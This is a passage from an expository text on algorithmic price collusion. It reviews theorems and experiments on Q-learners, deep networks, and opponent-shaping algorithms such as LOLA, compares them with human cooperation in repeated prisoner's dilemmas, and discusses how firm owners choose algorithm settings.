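Learners may not find a strategy even if it is stable. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) describes the algorithms shown to collude as having no theoretical guarantee of convergence. Bertrand and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under certain conditions, two ordinary Q-learners that remember one round move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

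The basic theorem covers self-play without exploration, where both players act on the same table of estimates. If their last actions matched, their next actions therefore match too. The players start after a round of mutual defection, with a higher estimate for defecting than for cooperating in every situation.

In the running example with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the starting estimates after mutual defection are 300 for the high price and 310 for the low one. After mutual cooperation, they are 340 and 350. The pair then passes through three strategies.

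| Rounds | Strategy | What the sellers do | The estimate that changes their strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Always defect | Both charge the low price | Low price after mutual defection: falls from 310 to just below 300 |
| 20–25 | Lose-shift | Both switch between the high and the low price every round | Low price after mutual cooperation: falls from 350 to about 338, below 340 |
| 26 onwards | Win-stay, lose-shift | Both charge the high price | None |

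In the first 19 rounds, each seller earns 25 a round, which is worth only 250 if it continues forever. The estimate for the low price falls towards 250 and eventually drops below the estimate for the high price, which stays at 300 because the sellers never try that price.

From round 20, the sellers charge the high price after mutual defection but still charge the low price after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. The sellers alternate between earning 40 and earning 25. The estimate for the low price after mutual cooperation starts at 350, more than this alternation can yield, so it falls as well. Once it is below 340, the sellers keep charging the high price after mutual cooperation. From round 26 they earn 40 every round, and the estimate for staying at the high price climbs towards 400.

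The theorem holds for any starting values within certain limits, and each limit keeps one of these steps from failing:

- After mutual defection, the estimate for the high price must be above 250, the value of defecting for ever. Otherwise the estimate for the low price never falls below it, and the sellers always defect.
- After mutual cooperation, the estimate for the high price must be above 321, the value of the alternation starting from a low-price round. Otherwise the sellers alternate for ever. It must also be above the starting estimate for the low price after mutual defection, which keeps the sellers from slipping back into always defecting during the alternation.
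- The same estimate must be below 400, the value of cooperating for ever. If it were higher, mutual cooperation would earn less than expected, and the estimate could fall until undercutting looked better again.

The theorem also requires the estimate for the high price after mutual defection to be below 321. Bertrand and colleagues call suitable starting values optimistic, because the sellers must expect to earn more by cooperating than they currently earn by defecting. In their simulations, the pair failed to reach win-stay, lose-shift when any one of the assumptions did not hold.

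The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/α, so halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time. The pair in the example cooperates after only 25 rounds, whereas the pairs studied by Calvano and colleagues, which began by acting at random, needed well over 100,000 rounds to settle.

### Adding exploration and neural networks

Exploration makes the proof harder because the sellers' actions no longer always match. Bertrand and colleagues handle this by bounding how far a single update can move an estimate. The bound is α(T − S) / (1 − δ), which is 380α in the running example. If α is small, a few experiments cannot change which price has the higher estimate. If ε is also small, the sellers are very likely to experiment only a few times before the switches happen. They then follow almost the same path as they would without exploration.

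The theorem with exploration guarantees less than the one without. If α and ε are small enough, the pair reaches either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, and it is only half cooperative, since sellers in the running example would average 32.5 a round. The theorem also does not show how long a pair that keeps exploring stays with the strategy it reaches.

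Simulations by Bertrand and colleagues fill part of this gap. They ran 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each of several combinations of α and ε, with optimistic starting values. Cooperation was likely when α and ε were both small, but no pair learned to cooperate when each player departed from its preferred action in 20 per cent of rounds. The simulations used Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift in that game is only 0.125, which leaves far more room for error than in the running example.

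Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Nobody can set a network's starting estimates directly, so they first trained it against an opponent that acted at random. The best strategy against such an opponent is to always defect, and the estimates come out high because the opponent cooperates half the time. The network then played against itself, exploring less and less. After about 6,000 training steps, each using a large batch of actions, the players reached win-stay, lose-shift.

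The networks took a different path from the one in the theorem. They first learned to cooperate after their actions had differed, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and only at the end went back to defecting after their actions had differed. The evidence comes from only five runs of one small network, but it shows that the table is not essential.

The theorem's assumptions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary. In the running example at δ = 0.9, the same kind of preparation, training against a random rival, would give estimates of 375 for the low price and 363.5 for the high price in every situation. These values break two of the assumptions, but two sellers who share a table, start from these values and do not explore still reach win-stay, lose-shift in about 30 rounds.

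### What the proof leaves out

In the version without exploration, the sellers always act alike, so they never undercut each other and the payoffs T and S do not affect the learning path. With R at 32 and suitable starting values, the pair would reach the same four instructions, even though undercutting a win-stay, lose-shift rival would then be profitable at any discount factor δ. Bertrand and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that δ is high enough for the strategy to be an equilibrium, which the learning itself does not test.

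The sellers do not learn to punish either. They start by always defecting, including after a round in which their actions differed. Without exploration, such rounds never occur, so this rule stays unchanged and becomes the punishment in win-stay, lose-shift. The sellers learn only to cooperate after rounds in which both cooperated or both defected. With exploration, their actions do sometimes differ, but the proof relies on this happening too rarely to change the rule. For patient sellers, the result is the same either way, because further learning would also support this punishment.

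The shared table matters more than it may seem. Suppose each seller has its own table, and the starting estimate for the high price after mutual defection is 300 for the first seller and 290 for the second. Let both start with an estimate of 310 for the low price in every situation where their actions differed, and leave the rest as before. In round 20, the first seller raises its price alone. It earns 12, and its estimate for the high price falls below its estimate for the low price, so it returns to the low price. Its rival earns 50, and the rival's estimate for the low price rises. The two have moved further from cooperation, even though both sets of starting values satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

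Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. Even if two firms bought identical software from the same supplier, each copy would normally learn from its own firm's results. The theorem would describe them only if the supplier pooled those results and set both firms' prices from the pooled estimates. A competition authority would probably recognize that easily as coordination.

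### Sellers with separate tables

Barfuss and Meylahn gave each player its own table and random starting values. They separated the effect of the starting point on the outcome from the effect of randomness in learning.

To isolate the effect of the starting point, they replaced every random update with its average. With a learning rate of 1, at most 1.6 per cent of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs. When both α and ε were below 0.1, up to 40 to 50 per cent of 250 random starting points led to that strategy. At higher values of either, more than half led to always defect.

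They then restored some randomness by having the players update their estimates from averages over a batch of experiences. Over time, the share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose to more than 80 per cent, about twice the level without noise. The shares using always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations move pairs out of these two strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, so pairs gradually collect in the cooperative strategy.

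This suggests that cooperation between separate learners does not depend on a lucky start. But Barfuss and Meylahn showed the effect of noise only for example settings, and in both of their games a player loses little by cooperating alone. If their payoffs are rescaled so that R is 40 and P is 25, S is about 22 in both games, compared with 12 in the running example. A seller that tries the high price alone therefore loses about 3 in their games and 13 in the running example, and the smaller loss makes it easier to stop always defecting. The share of cooperating pairs could well be lower in the running example.

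Cooperation also took a long time. Players that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and players that learned in batches needed about 100,000. Even a seller that reprices every minute would take nearly two years to play a million rounds. Firms could shorten this by first training their software in a simulated market, but what it learned there would depend on how the simulated rival behaved.

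### What longer memories allow

Sellers with longer memories can share the gains in many other ways. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome in which each earns more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the running example, that minimum is 25 a round, which a seller can always secure by charging the low price.

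Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a version of this for Q-learners with limited memory, in games with any finite number of players and actions. For almost any such division of payoffs, Q-learners that are patient enough and remember enough rounds can maintain an equilibrium that comes close to it. If their estimates start near the equilibrium values and their updates are small enough, they will very probably follow the equilibrium strategies for ever.

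The result shows that learning does not drive sellers away from an equilibrium they are already close to, but it does not show how they would get there from elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to any equilibrium in which any deviation strictly lowers the deviating seller's payoff. Always defecting is one such equilibrium, so competitive prices can be just as persistent as high ones.

The theorem also covers unequal outcomes. For example, seller A could undercut every second round while seller B always charges the high price. A would average 45 a round and B 26, which is still slightly better for B than mutual defection. Under this arrangement, B has to leave a single undercut unpunished, but if it remembers only one round, it cannot tell whether A has undercut once or several times in a row. A would therefore undercut every time. If B remembers two rounds, it can punish the second undercut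 in a row, and very patient sellers could keep the arrangement going.

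## Do algorithms cooperate as much as people do?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners usually cooperate less than people. They cooperate as much as people only if they explore a lot, give heavy weight to future rewards and earn much more by cooperating than by competing. In a simple market with two sellers and six prices, however, trained algorithms kept prices higher than people did.

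### What makes people cooperate

In most laboratory experiments, participants play a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner for each one. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants across 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

With experience, people learn to cooperate less in games where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, but only about half cooperate even in games where it can. In their first game, 34 per cent cooperated in the opening round if cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 51 per cent if it could. By their seventh game, the figures were 14 and 49 per cent.

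A better guide to their behaviour is how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. Suppose two sellers in the running example have a discount factor of 0.75 and choose between grim trigger and always defecting. The table gives a seller's discounted earnings.

| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

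Compared with always defecting, a seller who plays grim trigger earns 35 more if the rival also plays it and loses 13 if the rival always defects. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the probability that the rival plays it is at least 13 / (13 + 35), or 27 per cent. At δ = 0.5, that threshold rises to 72 per cent. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant if the threshold is at most one half. By the seventh game, 56 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 16 per cent when it was not.

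Cooperation is very common only where the required probability is well below one half. This probability depends on S, the payoff from cooperating alone, because the loss of 13 is P − S. The equilibrium threshold for grim trigger does not depend on S, yet people cooperate less when they lose more by cooperating alone.

People are also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their partner in the previous game opened that way, even though the new partner is usually someone else.

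### Twelve games for people and algorithms

Kasberger and colleagues compared people with algorithms in twelve games, combining three values of R with four of δ. For each game they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with a memory of one round, a learning rate of 0.15 and exploration that declined over time. Training ended when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers then froze the strategies and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

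Earlier experiments supplied the human data for eight of the games. For the other four, with R at 40 or 48 and δ at 0.9 or 0.95, the researchers recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each person played up to 15 games, changing partners within a group of ten between games.

The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative, first for people and then for algorithms.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
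|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.35 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.9 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms did in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more as R and δ rose, so the market conditions that help people collude seem to help these algorithms collude too.

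The widest gap is at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated 60 per cent of the time and algorithms almost never. Cooperation is an equilibrium in that game, and a seller would need only 27 per cent confidence that its rival will cooperate to try it. The algorithms' early training may explain part of their failure. At first, each faces a rival that acts almost at random and so neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection. The best reply to such a rival is to defect, so the pair must then learn to cooperate after a period of mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people, by contrast, have cooperated with others all their lives and can guess what a partner intends.

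At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, people cooperated 41 percentage points more than algorithms, but the difference is not statistically significant. The algorithms' results had a standard deviation of 45 points, which means that most pairs cooperated either almost always or almost never. The test compares ranks, and a pair that always cooperates ranks above a human group that cooperates 80 per cent of the time. There were also only six human groups in that game, which made it harder to detect a difference.

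The human averages also include people's first attempts, whereas the algorithms had finished learning. In the four new games, people cooperated in 68 to 73 per cent of rounds in their first game and 86 to 99 per cent in their last, so comparing trained algorithms with experienced people would widen the gap. In games where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, the same comparison would probably narrow the gap, because people cooperate less as they gain experience.

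### When algorithms explore more

In the baseline version, an algorithm would try each price in each situation about 20 times on average by chance alone. Kasberger and colleagues also ran a version in which this average was 1,000. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in the six games with the most patient players.

| Game | People | Algorithms, baseline | Algorithms, more exploration | More exploration and a two-round memory |
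|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9, R = 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| δ = 0.9, R = 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 | 17 |
| δ = 0.9, R = 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 | 8 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 | 97 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 | 100 |

Algorithms with a one-round memory cooperated more than people at two settings, by 2 and 4 percentage points. This small lead depends on counting people's early games, because people cooperated 93 per cent of the time in their last game at both settings. Algorithms that remembered two rounds had a clearer lead.

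At δ = 0.9 and R = 48, more exploration raised cooperation from 66 to 81 per cent, still below the human rate. It reduced cooperation in the other three games in the table, most sharply at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, where 92 per cent of the algorithms that remember one round learned to always defect. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium in that game, although Kasberger and colleagues count it as one and therefore find the result notable. When R is 32, one round of punishment is too mild to deter undercutting at any discount factor. That leaves grim trigger as the only cooperative equilibrium for two sellers who remember one round, and the algorithms hardly ever learned it. Most of the cooperation that disappeared was therefore seeming collusion.

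This does not explain why more exploration halved cooperation at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, where win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. An equilibrium that deters undercutting by only a small margin may be hard to learn while the rival keeps experimenting.

Kasberger and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration with each of three memory lengths. In every case, people cooperated more than the algorithms, by 20 to 50 percentage points averaged over the twelve games. The algorithms' starting estimates mattered mainly at δ = 0.95. With R = 40, the most optimistic estimates raised the algorithms' cooperation from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the human rate of 83 per cent.

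### Different ways of cooperating

People and algorithms also use different strategies to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates of people's strategies in 17 experimental settings. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of them, and win-stay, lose-shift was never common.

The new experiments by Kasberger and colleagues fit this pattern. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and their variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's strategies. Many of the variants are more tolerant than the originals. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, an estimated 63 per cent of people used a strategy that punishes only after two or three defections in a row, which is impossible for an algorithm that remembers only one round.

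The next table shows how often, in percent, the algorithms learned each strategy in the same four games with baseline exploration. Lose-shift cooperates only after mutual defection, and Kasberger and colleagues call it "win-shift, lose-shift".

| Strategy | δ = 0.9, R = 40 | δ = 0.95, R = 40 | δ = 0.9, R = 48 | δ = 0.95, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
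| Tit-for-tat | 7 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Lose-shift | 7 | 9 | 56 | 64 |
| Other | 18 | 18 | 7 | 10 |

When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, cooperation at R = 48 falls from 66 to 60 per cent because more pairs learn lose-shift and fewer cooperate in every round. Two lose-shift sellers cooperate only every second round.

Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, but at R = 48 it earns only slightly less than the best reply. Two sellers who both use it average 36.5 a round. If one switched to always defecting, it would alternate between earning 50 and 25, which averages 37.5, a gain of only 1 a round. At R = 40 the gain would be 5. The algorithms are therefore most likely to learn lose-shift when they lose least by keeping it.

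Exploration makes such a missed opportunity easier to find. Across the four games, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy once an algorithm could expect to try each price at random at least 100 times in each situation. Lose-shift became less common at high levels of exploration.

### Changing partners during training

The algorithms trained with one partner throughout, while the people changed partners after every game. Kasberger and colleagues changed the algorithms' training in two steps to see whether this difference mattered.

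The researchers first kept each pair together but divided its training into separate games of random length, each with its own opening move. Cooperation hardly changed, and "lose-shift" and "win-stay, lose-shift" remained the main cooperative strategies.

They then trained algorithms in groups of ten and changed partners at random after every game, as in the laboratory. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48. Lose-shift disappeared, and where the algorithms cooperated, they mostly used grim trigger or a close variant.

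It makes sense that lose-shift disappeared, because two sellers can alternate prices together only if both have learned to. The success of grim trigger is harder to explain. A new game gives two grim-trigger sellers a fresh start after an experiment has set them defecting, but the pairs in the first variation also had fresh starts and did not turn to grim trigger. Either changing partners or the longer training that a group of ten needs before all its members settle must therefore have contributed.

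Training algorithms with changing partners is closer to what laboratory participants experience, and it makes the algorithms look even less cooperative. But sellers in a real market often face the same rivals for years, which is closer to training with a fixed partner.

### People and algorithms in one market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared people with Q-learners in a market and had people compete against Q-learners. Two or three sellers offered the same product to 60 simulated customers, each of whom would pay up to 4 for one unit. The sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The cheapest seller served every customer, and sellers that tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Werner used 1 as the competitive price, and joint profits were highest at a price of 4.

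The experiment involved 313 participants, who played three games with δ = 0.95. Some made no decisions and received an algorithm's profits, so a person competing with an algorithm was still competing with another person for money. Those who set prices knew which sellers were algorithms but not what rules the algorithms followed. The table shows average market prices, and the averages for people cover all three games.

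| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person and two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

Pairs of people raised their average price from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, but pairs of algorithms charged significantly more in every game. Groups of three people raised theirs from 1.57 to 2.40, and by then their prices no longer differed significantly from those of three algorithms.

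The temptation to undercut was no weaker than in the running example. With two sellers, each earns 120 if both charge 4 and 30 if both charge 1. A seller that charges 3 while the other charges 4 earns 180. Grim trigger therefore needs a discount factor of at least (180 − 120) / (180 − 30) = 0.4, and win-stay, lose-shift needs at least (180 − 120) / (120 − 30) ≈ 0.67. Both thresholds are the same as in the running example with R = 40.

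Exploration is a more likely explanation for the algorithms' high prices. Werner tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 simulations of each. In the algorithm chosen for two sellers, the rate of random choices took about 69 million rounds to halve, compared with about 1,300 in Kasberger and colleagues' baseline. Werner's algorithm had to learn 216 estimates instead of 8, but by Kasberger and colleagues' measure, it would still be expected to try each price at random more than 100,000 times in each situation, compared with 20 in their baseline. Werner found similar results with other settings, but even the lowest level of exploration tested would give about 54 such tries.

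Werner's market also resembles the prisoner's dilemma games in which heavily exploring algorithms cooperated more than people. Sellers are very patient, and cooperating earns them four times as much as competing. A seller that raises its price alone loses 30, a third of what mutual cooperation would add to its profit. In the running example, it loses 13, almost nine tenths of that gain.

People had a harder task than in the prisoner's dilemma because they had to settle on one of several high prices without communicating, and they played three games instead of up to 15. Their average price in the third game was 61 per cent of the way from 1 to 4, whereas people cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds at the same δ in the running example. Even with more practice, in additional sessions of six games, pairs of algorithms charged more than pairs of people.

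Most of the algorithms' high prices counted as collusion under the strategy definition. In 81 per cent of the two-seller simulations, the algorithms' learned strategies made undercutting unprofitable.

For the markets that included people, Werner selected an algorithm that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to return to high prices after an undercut. It had learned a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if every seller had charged 4 or every seller had charged 1 in the last round, and it charged 1 otherwise. The 100 best two-seller algorithms by this standard had all learned the same rule. The selected algorithm stopped learning before it competed with people.

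By the last game, an estimated 61 per cent of people facing one such algorithm always cooperated with it. Another 29 per cent tried to exploit it by charging 3 whenever it returned to 4, and then 1 while it punished them. This earned them 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 a round they would have earned by cooperating. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the kind of opponent and how it plays.

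A person facing two such algorithms can also earn more by exploiting them in the same way. The person's earnings alternate between 180 and 20, an average of 100 a round, compared with 80 from cooperating. Yet only 29 per cent of people used this strategy, while 48 per cent always cooperated. When two people faced one algorithm, both had to charge 4 to keep it at that price. They mostly failed to coordinate, and the average price was lower than when three people played together.

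## Can an algorithm be designed to cooperate, and would its owner choose it?

Researchers have designed several kinds of algorithm that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and a seller often has good reason to choose one. That choice is safe only if rivals cannot exploit the algorithm, and whether they can depends on the payoffs and on the rivals' software.

In most of the experiments described so far, cooperation was a by-product of learning from payoffs. Werner came closer to designing it by choosing a profitable, hard-to-exploit algorithm from many trained ones. A designer can go further and make the algorithm account for the fact that its rival is also learning.

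### Anticipating how a rival will learn

Q-learning treats a rival as a fixed part of its environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm, LOLA, that predicts how the rival will adjust its strategy next and tries to influence that adjustment.

They compare it with a naive learner, which keeps making small changes to its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff, as if the rival's strategy would stay the same. Let x describe the seller's strategy, y the rival's, and V₁ and V₂ their long-run payoffs. A naive seller changes x in proportion to ∂V₁/∂x, the rate at which its payoff rises with x. A LOLA seller changes x in proportion to

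∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y),

where η is the size of the step it expects the rival to take. In the added term, ∂V₁/∂y is what the seller would gain from a change in the rival's strategy. The last factor is how much the seller can strengthen the rival's incentive to make that change.

A simplified version of the running example shows the difference. Suppose the rival charges the high price with probability y, regardless of past prices. The seller charges the high price with probability x if the rival did so in the previous round, and otherwise charges the low price. Both sellers are very patient, and x and y start at 0, so both always defect at first.

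A naive seller has no reason to raise x, because the rival never charges the high price and so the seller's response to it never matters. A LOLA seller also considers the rival's incentives. Each high price costs the rival 13 now and earns it an extra 25x in the next round, so its incentive to raise its price is 25x − 13. This incentive grows by 25 for each unit of x, and the seller gains 25 whenever the rival charges the high price. Multiplying the two gives an added term of 625η, so the seller raises x. Once x passes 13/25 = 0.52, even a naive rival starts to raise its price. At x = 1 the seller plays tit-for-tat.

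Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with a memory of one round, a discount factor of 0.96 and payoffs of T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost complete defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to complete cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers.

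They also let the two kinds of learner play each other. The table shows what an owner earned per round from each.

| | Rival is a naive learner | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earned more against either rival, so it is the dominant choice, and both owners do well when both choose it. The choice between the two algorithms is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, although the game the algorithms play is. A more elaborate version, which assumes that its rival uses LOLA, earned only −1.17 against LOLA, so owners gained nothing by switching to it. Foerster and colleagues left open whether a rival that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

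In these runs, each learner could read the exact numbers that made up its rival's strategy, which a real seller could not do. The researchers then had learners estimate those numbers from the rival's past actions. They tested this in a game where two players collect red and blue coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA players that could read each other's strategies took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Those using estimates did so about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than naive learners, which picked up coins indiscriminately.

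### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA assumes that its rival is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each assumes it can steer the other without having to adapt itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why such learners can still end up cooperating.

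Their explanation starts from extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorting seller makes cooperation the rival's best reply but keeps most of the gain. In the running example, it could charge the low price whenever the rival had just charged the low price. If the rival had just charged the high price, it would charge the high price about 76 per cent of the time if it had also charged the high price in that round, and 81 per cent of the time if it had undercut. The rival then earns 25 a round if it always charges the low price and an average of 33.6 if it always charges the high price. In the second case, the extorting seller averages 42.3.

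Meulemans and colleagues found that learners that take their rivals' learning into account discover extortion when they play naive learners, even if they start by always defecting. When two extorting learners then train against each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both become cooperative. But a group made up only of learners that take their rivals' learning into account kept defecting. To reach cooperation, the group needed some naive members, whose learning the others could see and influence.

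This also explains LOLA's success. LOLA simulates its rival taking a small naive step from its current strategy, so it faces both a naive learner and something close to its real rival. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA simulate many steps, the simulated rival became too different from the real one. The learners then tried to extort each other and earned little.

Their own algorithm observes long histories of play in which the rival updates many times, and it does not need to read the rival's strategy. In mixed groups, these algorithms extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, although they were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

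Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the special machinery in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their neural networks learned by ordinary trial and error over games of 100 rounds. Half of the games were against another learning network and half against a randomly drawn memory-one strategy. The networks had to identify their opponent during each game, and they learned to cooperate with each other. The networks ended up defecting when the researchers either identified the opponent for them or removed the random strategies.

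Weis and colleagues argue that a network that adapts to its opponent during a game can be extorted, just as a naive learner can, and that when players extort each other, they again end up cooperating. If so, a developer who trains pricing software against many different simulated rivals to make it adaptable could unintentionally make it cooperative.

The evidence is weaker for the newer methods than for LOLA. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reproduced the LOLA result almost exactly, with averages of −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive pairs. It also reproduced the finding that the algorithm of Meulemans and colleagues extorts naive learners, but not the finding that the algorithm cooperates in mixed groups, where it scored 0.035 on a check that required at least 0.5. Two other recent methods, including Advantage Alignment, also failed their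 checks. Differences in implementation may explain these failures, but the two studies that found cooperation in mixed groups share several authors, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Researchers have also applied these methods to language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and defected against opponents that always defected. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained models to exploit opponents that were still learning.

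### Writing cooperation into the program

A designer can also program the cooperation directly. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm called S# to cooperate with both people and other programs. It switches between ready-made strategies, some of which aim for a particular way of sharing the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. It also exchanges short messages with its partner. In several repeated games with these messages, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. Between competing sellers, such messages would be direct communication about prices.

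Foerster and colleagues object that earlier algorithms of this kind, including one that Crandall developed with Michael Goodrich, had rules for reciprocity coded into them, which limits the situations they can handle. This limit may matter little to a seller in a familiar market, who can write tit-for-tat in one line of code.

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without repeated play. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz has each owner submit a program that receives the other program's text before it acts. Suppose both owners submit a program that charges the high price if the rival's program is identical to it, and the low price otherwise. Both programs then charge the high price, and each owner earns 40. If one owner submits any other program, the rival charges the low price and that owner earns at most 25, so neither gains by switching.

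The usual argument for defecting assumes that the rival's price stays fixed when the seller changes its own. Here the rival's price depends on which program the seller submits, so the argument does not apply. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. This is essentially the same range that the folk theorem gives for patient players in a repeated game. Programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

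The rule is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would both charge the low price. Competing firms also seldom see each other's code and could hardly write identical programs without agreeing to do so.

### When owners choose how much to explore

Owners who already use Q-learning choose only its settings. Dolgopolov gave advice on one of these, the learning rate. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies the choice of exploration.

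In this model, two owners simultaneously choose exploration rates ε between 0 and 1 for their memoryless Q-learners. The learners then play forever at those rates, and each owner receives its learner's long-run average payoff. The learners' starting estimates are random, and every combination within a certain range is possible. Conjeaud proves that, in every equilibrium of the owners' choice of rates, both owners earn more than they would in the equilibrium of a single round. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma and a wider class of games, including some with many prices.

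To see why, suppose first that only one owner's algorithm explores. The other algorithm will sooner or later face a long run of low prices, which pushes its estimate for the high price below its estimate for the low one. Because it never explores, it then charges the low price forever. The exploring algorithm also learns to charge the low price, but its continued exploration makes it charge the high price in 5 per cent of rounds in the running example with ε = 0.1. It earns 24.35 on average, while the algorithm that never explores earns 26.25.

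If neither algorithm explores, some starting estimates lead to permanent cooperation and others to permanent defection, but none gives either owner a long-run average payoff below 25. The expected payoff across all possible starts is therefore above 25.

An owner who chooses not to explore thus earns more than 25 whatever the rival chooses, so no owner would keep an exploration rate that earned 25 or less. If neither explores, an owner who started exploring would earn less than 25, so that pair of choices is an equilibrium. Always charging the low price would not earn an owner more either, because the rival's algorithm would eventually follow and both would earn 25.

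Conjeaud calls all these equilibria collusive, but the theorem guarantees only that payoffs exceed the competitive level, perhaps by very little. The algorithms also have no memory, so this is seeming collusion under the strategy definition. It can last even though the owners choose rationally, because they choose only how much their algorithms explore.

Conjeaud simulated a market with two sellers and 15 prices, testing 1,600 pairs of exploration rates and running each pair 50 times for two million rounds. Besides the equilibrium without exploration, there was one in which both owners chose higher exploration rates than would have maximised their joint profit.

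Simulations of Banchio and Mantegazza's game show why owners make their algorithms explore too much. An algorithm that explores more than its rival undercuts more often during cooperative spells. It also learns sooner that undercutting earns more, and for a while it exploits a rival that is still cooperating. The extra exploration shortens the cooperative spells, and a high enough rate prevents them, so owners limit how much their algorithms explore. With more players, each algorithm's exploration does less harm to cooperation, so owners choose higher rates and payoffs move closer to the competitive level.

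Owners might also choose to favour cooperation directly. Conjeaud describes a 2023 model by Compte in which owners can give their Q-learners a bias towards cooperating. Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma produced equilibria in which owners chose to add this bias.

Researchers disagree about how differences between the algorithms' settings affect cooperation. Conjeaud finds that two algorithms are less likely to start cooperating when their exploration rates differ. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), which also treats the settings as something firms choose, concludes that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

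### Choosing among trained algorithms

The owners in Conjeaud's model care only about the long run, so they ignore losses made while the algorithms settle. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that in many industries the losses from unlimited exploration would bankrupt a firm or get its managers fired. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, therefore study owners who train their algorithms in advance and then use them for a limited period.

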